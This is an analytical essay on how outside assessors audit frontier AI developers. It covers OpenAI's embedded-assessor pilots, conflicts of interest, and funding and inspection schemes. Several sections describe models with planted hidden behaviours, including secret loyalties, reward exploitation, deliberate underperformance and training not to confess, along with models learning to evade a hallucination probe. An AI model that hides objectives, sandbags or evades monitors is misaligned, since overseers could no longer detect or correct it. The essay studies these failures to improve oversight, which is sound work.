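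On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same and to give them "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

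By November OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from California, filed in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The four assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Code, training data and results, checkpoints, reasoning traces and monitoring records |
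| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, raw chains of thought, test results and safety documents |

Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

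OpenAI describes only Goodfire's work as an analysis of model internals. The other three assessors get evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as checkpoints and unedited reasoning, but most of it is what a model wrote or did and OpenAI's records of it.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. That run is a sensible one to examine because it's where OpenAI is training its models most intensively. PCAOB inspectors, however, choose for themselves which audits to open.

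### Who pays the assessors

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI is also giving Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests. METR, a non-profit, generally declines payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits and free use of their models.

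These contributions are valuable because running large models thousands of times is expensive. But an assessor has little use for them outside the assessment, so they give it much less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would.

OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the results, which would remove the most direct incentive to report favorable ones.

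The assessors may still fear losing next year's access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI has also agreed only provisionally to a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor its models. OpenAI could offer less generous terms in the second round to an assessor that embarrassed it in the first. The prospect of future access could therefore influence assessors much as future fees influence auditors in DeAngelo's account, though there is no evidence that it has influenced any of the four. Transluce and METR would also lose much of their value to donors and the public if they seemed to be protecting OpenAI.

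Goodfire, by contrast, is a private company that sells an interpretability platform, which is software for studying what happens inside a model. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and it expects them to use the findings to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

In his newsletter thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its work resembles consulting more than an audit. If Goodfire helps correct a training run and later gives an opinion on the resulting model, it will be reviewing its own work.

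Apollo has milder forms of the same problem. It published research with OpenAI on training intended to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages similar behaviour. Its role in the research was to stress-test OpenAI's methods, so it had reason to find their faults. Apollo also sells a monitoring product called Watcher. A company that both assesses developers and sells them monitoring software has a conflict of interest like those Congress addressed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the SEC's rules on disclosing auditors' fees do not cover AI assessors.

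### Who chooses the people

Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs such checks before it gives outsiders access to unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use them to keep out a researcher it finds difficult. Enron's managers had to complain to Andersen to have Carl Bass removed from Enron matters, whereas OpenAI can object before an assessor starts.

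OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who thinks a safety test was badly run therefore couldn't tell Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and might decide not to raise it.

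Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked. She also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. This helps assessors who know whom to ask for, but does little to reveal problems they have never heard of.

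### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to check them. Apollo plans two reports. The first will cover whether training encourages models to undermine their controls, and the second will cover tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour.

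Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this or find the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo had no access to the records, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

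This rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. If the managers refuse, the auditors can't give a clean opinion, and the company has to explain that to its investors. OpenAI faces no comparable consequence when it declines an attestation, beyond a sentence in Apollo's report.

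Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prohibits Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, one of which may well be the company's most capable. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception only in an internal model, the public report could not include that failure.

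The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so the directors will know more than the public. As at Enron, informing directors helps only if they act on what they learn.

OpenAI's protocols also include a delay between reporting a problem and publishing it. Security researchers commonly allow such delays because describing a way around a safeguard before it is fixed would help attackers. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding about misconduct or a missed test.

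These assessors will tell the public more about the conditions of their work than auditors usually do. Transluce intends to list what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

### Disputes and conflicts of interest

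If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, so appealing to it is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work Transluce is examining. But the committee is still part of OpenAI, and nobody outside OpenAI can compel the company to hand over a document.

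Audit committees play a similar role in accounting, but a financial auditor who is denied evidence can also decline to give an opinion, while Transluce can only ask for more access and publish the response it gets.

OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and a company it assesses, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for some auditors. Few people know how to assess the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers or could earn far more by joining one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. As with PCAOB inspectors, such experience is useful, but an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient even if the assessor's organisation takes no fee.

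### How the agreements compare with employee-level access

OpenAI has not given these assessors the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information that is technically difficult to provide, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

In October, METR had described what it would ideally need to study unreleased models. According to Mother Jones, this included access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

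Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which is a more serious problem than the lack of Slack. Each one examines how a model behaves or how well OpenAI can study it. A company could do well on all four and still ignore its rules when a release date was close. He still welcomes the agreements, particularly because no one forced OpenAI to do anything, and thinks it chose credible partners.

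In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work. Apollo warned that the limits might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Both points are fair, since four months of access to training records goes well beyond sending prompts to a finished model, and even employees at a large company can't open every file. But Altman didn't mention a long trial period when he made the September pledge, and OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to a different commitment, the White House accord. The second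 assessments, planned for 2027, will show whether OpenAI is working towards the original pledge or has replaced it with something weaker.

### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. All three have since criticised the November terms, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

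One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating, since Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. His account is useful evidence because he saw the talks, though he had just lost his job and had reason to be angry.

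Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the three researchers. An AI company has to protect its secrets, and an employee who is right about safety can still break a reasonable confidentiality rule. But thezvi points out that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors even if OpenAI was justified. An employee deciding how frank to be with Apollo will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs after helping an earlier investigation.

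Financial auditors have more legal support than AI assessors. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits a company's officers and directors from coercing or misleading its auditor in order to make its accounts misleading. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within their company, but an outside assessor is not an employee.

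### Anthropic and the assessors' own standards

Anthropic made its pledge first, and it too promised employee-level access, according to thezvi. Amodei said Anthropic would embed evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In early November METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR cites it as an example of outside work that has raised public concern about the risks. The findings led some people to demand new regulation of the industry. This is modest evidence that assessors can be frank about a developer that controls their access, though frankness about rapid progress may harm a developer less than a finding that it broke its own rules.

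Assessors have also begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for assessments, including those on payment and conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. It also has its own independence and transparency policy.

A shared standard makes it harder for a developer to play assessors off against one another, because an assessor can refuse terms below the minimum and say that others would refuse them too. It also lets readers compare reports. OpenAI has given its four assessors very different amounts of time and access, so a clean report from one may mean much less than one from another. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an assessor who doesn't follow it. The people it governs also wrote it, as American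 auditors wrote their own standards before 2002.

### What outside rules require

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that chose a friendlier assessor to satisfy it would risk bad publicity but not a fine. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

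Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators examine their most powerful models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code makes outside evaluation more common, but developers still choose their evaluators.

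Many of the code's other rules concern competence. Apollo Research (2026) notes that it requires scientific rigour, methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. These would help an assessor discover a problem, but they do less to ensure that an assessor who depends on the developer reports it.

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. Developers must now disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but in principle they could use none. The 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits.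 The state would have screened the certifiers, but a developer could still have looked for the most lenient one.

AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. The bill adopted the PCAOB's registration of auditors but not its regular inspections.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would give assessors steadier work than occasional pilots. If developers choose and pay the assessors, the assessors will also risk losing annual fees. Transluce and METR have so far avoided that risk by working without payment.

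## What the audit record implies for examining model internals

The history of company auditing gives readers a reason to be cautious about AI assessors. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer chooses its assessor and controls the assessor's fee, its access to the model, or both.
2. Interpreting a model's internals leaves wide room for judgement, because the field has no agreed standard for a safe result.
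3. A mistaken favourable verdict may never come to light, so lawsuits and lost reputation do little to discipline assessors.
4. No outside body repeats an assessor's work or inspects it.

If all four premises are true, a favourable verdict deserves less weight than its technical content suggests. This follows from how developers and assessors arrange their work, and does not imply that any assessor has softened a finding. Some premises are weaker than others, and some describe arrangements that would be fairly easy to change.

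### Dependence through access

An auditor who loses a client can look for another company, but an assessor whom OpenAI shuts out cannot study OpenAI's unreleased models anywhere else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk. Some of the paper's more than 40 contributors know this pressure first-hand because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

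A developer may also control what an assessor publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. It also warned that its measurement of the model's software skills depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results, a caveat that an assessor eager to please might have played down. Still, a right of approval gives the developer power over a report even if the developer never asks for a change.

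Auditors can protect their independence by spreading their fees across many clients, but there are only a few leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An assessor that divided its work equally among seven developers would get about 14 per cent of its fees from each.

Even METR and Transluce, which work without payment, need developers to give them access. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to follow financial auditors in drawing adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A refusal would then hurt the developer if a regulator or a large customer insisted on seeing the assessors' conclusions.

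### Judgement without an agreed standard

Researchers have several tools for studying a model's internals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates the model's activations into features, which researchers try to match with ideas such as "computer code" or "flattery". A logit lens translates activations from partway through the computation into tentative predictions of the next word. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, for example to push the model towards honesty. An assessor has to choose among these tools, decide which prompts to run and which results to discard as noise, and judge whether the remaining results are worrying.

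*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on models with planted behaviours. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder provided a useful clue by picking out features related to the format of competitive programming problems. But the AI agents investigating the model mostly asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to turn the clue into a reliable diagnosis. A human assessor who saw the same features could honestly report that they showed nothing wrong, even if that assessor preferred not to look further.

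Accounting also leaves room for judgement, but others can check an auditor's decision against its rules. Chewco needed outside equity of 3 per cent and had at most 1.3 per cent. No comparable threshold exists for a model's activations. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI that are detailed enough to apply, and say that assessors often don't state what would count as a pass.

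Assessors can narrow this room for judgement without waiting for a regulator. They can publish their methods and register in advance which questions they will ask, how they will measure the answers and what result would count as failure. An assessor who has registered what counts as failure would find it awkward to explain away such a result. Registration works less well for surprises, which are often what an assessor most needs to find, so assessors also need freedom to investigate things they did not plan to test.

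### What the auditing games found

Researchers use auditing games to test how well assessors can find hidden problems. They plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to identify it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams different access to a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring used during training. Three teams discovered this, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. The result is encouraging, but a game with four teams and one model can't show how much each kind of access helped. In another game that year, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

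People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models by combining 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

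| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Among the exceptions, sparse autoencoders helped the agent find one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With the generated openings, however, the agent found it in 15.

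Examining internals may still be useful despite these results. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and human experts with several months might use the same tools better. AI agents had also shown poor judgement in the Hugging Face investigation. But real hidden behaviour may be harder to find than behaviour researchers planted with narrow extra training.

Even the test models can mislead, because planting a behaviour can damage the rest of a model, as *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 published models that concealed a simple decision rule, and found that the models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. They then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The logit lens tended to reveal the rule better where this method restored more of a model's general ability.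 In another group of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

Some earlier tests may therefore have underrated the logit lens. But Wang and colleagues also found that one common training method left obvious traces of the planted behaviour in the activations, which would make other tools look better than they are. The models tested were all small, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest ones. Until researchers agree on realistic test models, a developer or assessor can cite a test that favours its preferred tool.

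### Whether anyone would discover a mistake

A company that invents profits usually runs short of cash eventually, but a model with a hidden objective may never encounter the situation that triggers it, and its developer may replace it within months. If the model does cause harm, investigators may blame a user or an ordinary software fault.

This matters for the calculation of when silence pays. Suppose that continued work with one developer brings an assessor $200,000 a year more than it costs. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, ten years of this is worth about $1.23 million today. If reporting a serious problem would end the relationship, silence pays unless exposure would cost the assessor at least this much:

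| Chance that the concealed problem comes to light | Loss needed to make silence unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 10% | $12.3 million |
| 1% | $123 million |
| 0.1% | $1.23 billion |

Small organisations that assess AI models do not have $1.23 billion to lose. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Larger fines would also hardly change assessors' incentives once exposure becomes very unlikely. Lawsuits may even make assessors more lenient, because a developer might sue over an unfavourable report that hurt its sales. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

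The chance of exposure is sometimes larger. Thousands of outsiders can query a model after its release, and the AuditBench results suggest that clever questioning sometimes reveals what the developer's chosen assessor missed. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems in July 2026 without access to OpenAI's models. Mistakes about models a company uses only internally are much harder for outsiders to discover.

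A low chance of exposure also affects assessors who would never knowingly conceal a problem. They seldom learn which of their past judgements were wrong, so they can't correct a habit of reading ambiguous evidence in the developer's favour.

### Examining the same weights twice

A developer can keep an exact copy of a model's weights for years, so a second team can run the same prompts through that copy and get practically the same activations, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure a factory's pollution again. By contrast, nobody can fully repeat an old company audit, because the stock has left the warehouse, staff have moved on and, in Andersen's case, some of the papers were shredded.

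No outside body currently repeats these examinations routinely, so the fourth premise holds, but developers and governments could choose to change that. A repeat examination would also make the other premises less serious, because it would raise the chance of exposure and show how far two competent teams differ when they judge the same evidence.

A second team reduces mistakes only if it works differently from the first. Suppose each team misses a hidden objective half the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it a quarter of the time. If they use the same tools and prompts, they may miss exactly the same cases, in which case the second examination would add nothing. The second team should therefore choose its own methods, and should not know the first team's verdict until it has reached its own.

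The weights are also only part of what an assessor needs to examine. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to other software without changing the weights, so it would need to keep records of these settings too. Even with those records, a second team can't recreate last year's conversations with staff.

### How far to discount a favourable verdict

Linda DeAngelo's distinction between finding a problem and reporting it helps show how much caution is reasonable. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 models have a hidden objective and that assessors never raise a false alarm.

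| Assessor | Finds | Reports, of those found | Hidden objectives among models with a favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong methods, independent | 80% | 100% | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| Strong methods, dependent | 80% | 50% | 12 of 92 (13%) |
| Weak methods, independent | 30% | 100% | 14 of 94 (15%) |
| Weak methods, dependent | 30% | 50% | 17 of 97 (18%) |

An auditor's dependence on the developer more than doubles the risk that remains after a favourable verdict when the audit methods are strong, but it makes little difference when they are weak, because readers can learn very little from the verdict anyway. The AuditBench success rates suggest that methods for finding hidden objectives are still closer to weak than strong. For now, better methods would probably help readers more than stricter independence rules, but those rules will matter more as the methods improve.

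When an assessor depends on a developer, readers have more reason to believe its criticism of that developer, so they need not discount an unfavourable verdict as they would a favourable one.

### Companies that sell the tools

Goodfire, which is helping to monitor and correct training runs at OpenAI, sells a platform called Ember. Customers can use it to study a model and also to change the model's behaviour, according to Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*.

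Correcting a model can make the model harder to judge afterwards. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes a Goodfire technique for reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire trains a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, to recognise hallucinations, then uses the probe's readings as a reward signal in further training. Critics worry that a model trained this way may learn to evade the probe instead of becoming more truthful, and Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath take this risk seriously.

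Suppose a model gives 200 false answers in a test and the probe flags 180 of them, or 90 per cent. After training, it flags only 18. If the probe still catches 90 per cent, 20 false answers remain. If the model has learned to hide most of them and the probe now catches only 20 per cent, 90 remain. The probe flags 18 in both cases, so someone has to check the answers by another method to tell which is true. If the company that built the probe and sold the training does the checking, that is self-review, and the company has an interest in finding that the probe still works.

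A seller of tools such as Goodfire may also be biased towards finding problems, since a striking discovery advertises its product. Goodfire's managers decided that staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run than selling the company to OpenAI, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Goodfire therefore has a commercial reason to please OpenAI, but one of its shareholders is Anthropic, a main competitor of OpenAI, which invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

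None of this shows that Goodfire's findings are wrong, and people with such conflicts do publish inconvenient results. Several of the researchers behind AuditBench work at Anthropic. They tested sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had built and reported little benefit overall.

A complete ban on tool companies as assessors would exclude some of the people who best understand the tools. A narrower rule would bar a company from giving a verdict on any model it had helped to train or correct. The company could still assess other developers' models, and it could explain its tool to a lead assessor who had no stake in the sale and took responsibility for the conclusion. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly allows an audit firm to sell accounting systems to companies it doesn't audit. A risk would remain if the tool company assessed a developer it hoped to sell to later.

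### Assurance levels and who pays

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an assessment can support. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly querying the model | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice |
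| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to systems, records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, or a sustained effort to conceal them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and any relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways of evading the checks |

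They call these costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. In January, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 with enough investment.

From AAL-3 upwards, assessors get full access to the internals of every model, and someone other than the company being examined must pay. At AAL-2, assessors may use some access to internals, for example to look for deliberate underperformance. The developer may still pay at that level if the assessors meet stricter rules on disclosure, cooling-off periods and dependence on one client. A developer that pays for an examination of its model's internals could therefore claim moderate assurance at most, however advanced the tools.

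The levels would stop a company from presenting three weeks of questions as a thorough investigation. But readers would have to trust the assessor to choose the right level, and an assessor who depends on the developer may be tempted to choose one that is too high. Someone else would need to check both the level and the verdict.

### What a levy would cost

Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses the assessors. In an example with seven developers, each gets one main assessment a year, which a second team repeats. The fund also pays for three short AAL-1 assessments of each developer's other models, at $600,000 per assessment. For AAL-3, the example uses $5 million as the value of "several million dollars".

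| Annual cost | Main assessment at AAL-2 | Main assessment at AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven main assessments | $7.0 million | $35.0 million |
| Seven repeat assessments | $7.0 million | $35.0 million |
| 21 short assessments | $12.6 million | $12.6 million |
| Administration, at 10% | $2.7 million | $8.3 million |
| Total | $29.3 million | $90.9 million |
| Average per developer | $4.2 million | $13.0 million |

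*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on such AI. It estimates that the leading companies each spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. If all seven companies spent only $19 billion each, the fund would raise $66.5 million. That would pay for the AAL-2 plan more than twice over, but the AAL-3 plan would need a rate of about 0.07 per cent. Even if the cost estimates are several times too low, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

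Access is the harder problem, because a developer that no longer paid its assessor could still give a strict assessor slow answers and incomplete records. The fund would need a legal right to send any qualified assessor, or at least an agreement that it would publish every refusal. It would also have to be independent of its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, could start the fund, with an independent non-profit to run it. If contributions stayed voluntary, a developer could threaten to stop contributing after a harsh report. A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for the PCAOB, would remove that threat.

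Brundage and colleagues discuss other payers, including insurers and business customers, but do not choose among them because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards a new payment model by the end of 2026.

### Rotation in a small field

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period with one developer, but there may be nobody suitable to take over. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time for the non-profits and government institutes that assess advanced AI. These organisations also specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so one can't simply replace the other.

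Long acquaintance between assessors and developers is not yet the main problem, because most assessments last weeks or months. Rotating the person who leads an assessment would be cheaper than rotating the organisation, though studies of audit partner rotation suggest the benefit would be modest. A second team working alongside the first would bring a fresh view without losing what the first had learned.

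Employment and share ownership are more urgent concerns, since many experts have worked for a developer and still own shares in it, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead assessors from owning shares in the developer they examine and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the developer could still do a narrow technical task under another person's lead. These rules are looser than those for company auditors, but stricter ones might leave too few people who can do the work.

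### An inspector for AI assessors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for assessors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who failed. A government would have final approval of the standards. They suggest that the body could inspect an assessment by giving a separate assessor the same access and having it repeat the work. PCAOB inspectors can only read an auditor's files, but an AI inspector could re-examine the model itself.

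Suppose an assessor works with seven developers that are equally valuable to it. It would lose one of them by reporting a serious problem, and all seven if it were caught hiding the problem. Hiding the problem is then in its interest only if the chance of exposure is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. An inspector that re-examined 30 per cent of assessments at random, and caught half of the concealed problems in them, would raise the chance to 15 per cent. The same calculation applies to unpaid assessors if they stand to lose access. An assessor that worked with only one developer would have much less to lose from exposure, so the inspector would need to check its work more often.

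The inspector could also measure competence directly by giving assessors models with planted behaviours and recording how many of the behaviours they find. Nobody tests company auditors by planting fraud in real companies. The test models would have to be realistic, for the reasons Wang and colleagues give, and assessors would have to be unable to tell them from the models they ordinarily assess.

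An inspector would add to the risk of theft, because more people would handle valuable weights. It would also have to recruit from the same small field as the assessors, and inspectors who hope to work for the firms they inspect may leak information to them, as happened with KPMG. The changes at the PCAOB since 2025 show how much an inspector can depend on the officials who appoint its board. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, and giving people from outside both industries a large share of the seats. Sharing appointments among governments would protect the body from any one of them, but it would be difficult to negotiate.

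### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Another proposal would leave more to competition. A government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers met them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the outcomes could lose its licence.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, argues that such verifiers could keep technical questions separate from political ones. Supporters also expect that verifiers would compete to find better ways to measure safety, and that the government would not have to write detailed technical rules that soon go out of date. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023. Their verifiers could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, whereas Fathom's could only refuse to certify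 it, and would lose income by doing so.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that developers would choose the verifier that did the minimum quickly and cheaply. He compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, they could go to a more lenient one. The government had approved these agencies too, but any penalty for leniency would come years later and would not threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would lose business at once. Scholl adds that some customers may not demand strict checks, because much of the harm from AI could fall on other people.

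Scholl's comparison is strongest where failures are rare or slow to appear. A government can withdraw a licence for bad outcomes only after it has seen them, which is too late if the outcome is a catastrophe. Protection from lawsuits would also leave a developer with less to lose, and so with less reason to want a strict verifier. But Scholl goes too far when he treats leniency as the only sensible business strategy. Some auditors have been stricter with their most important clients, apparently to protect their own reputations.

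Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science, and it would if every verifier got the same amount of work regardless of quality. But a public body could assign verifiers at random and still give more work to those that found more planted behaviours and whose verdicts a second team confirmed by examining the same weights. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, as the Gujarat auditors did when the researchers began paying bonuses for accurate readings.
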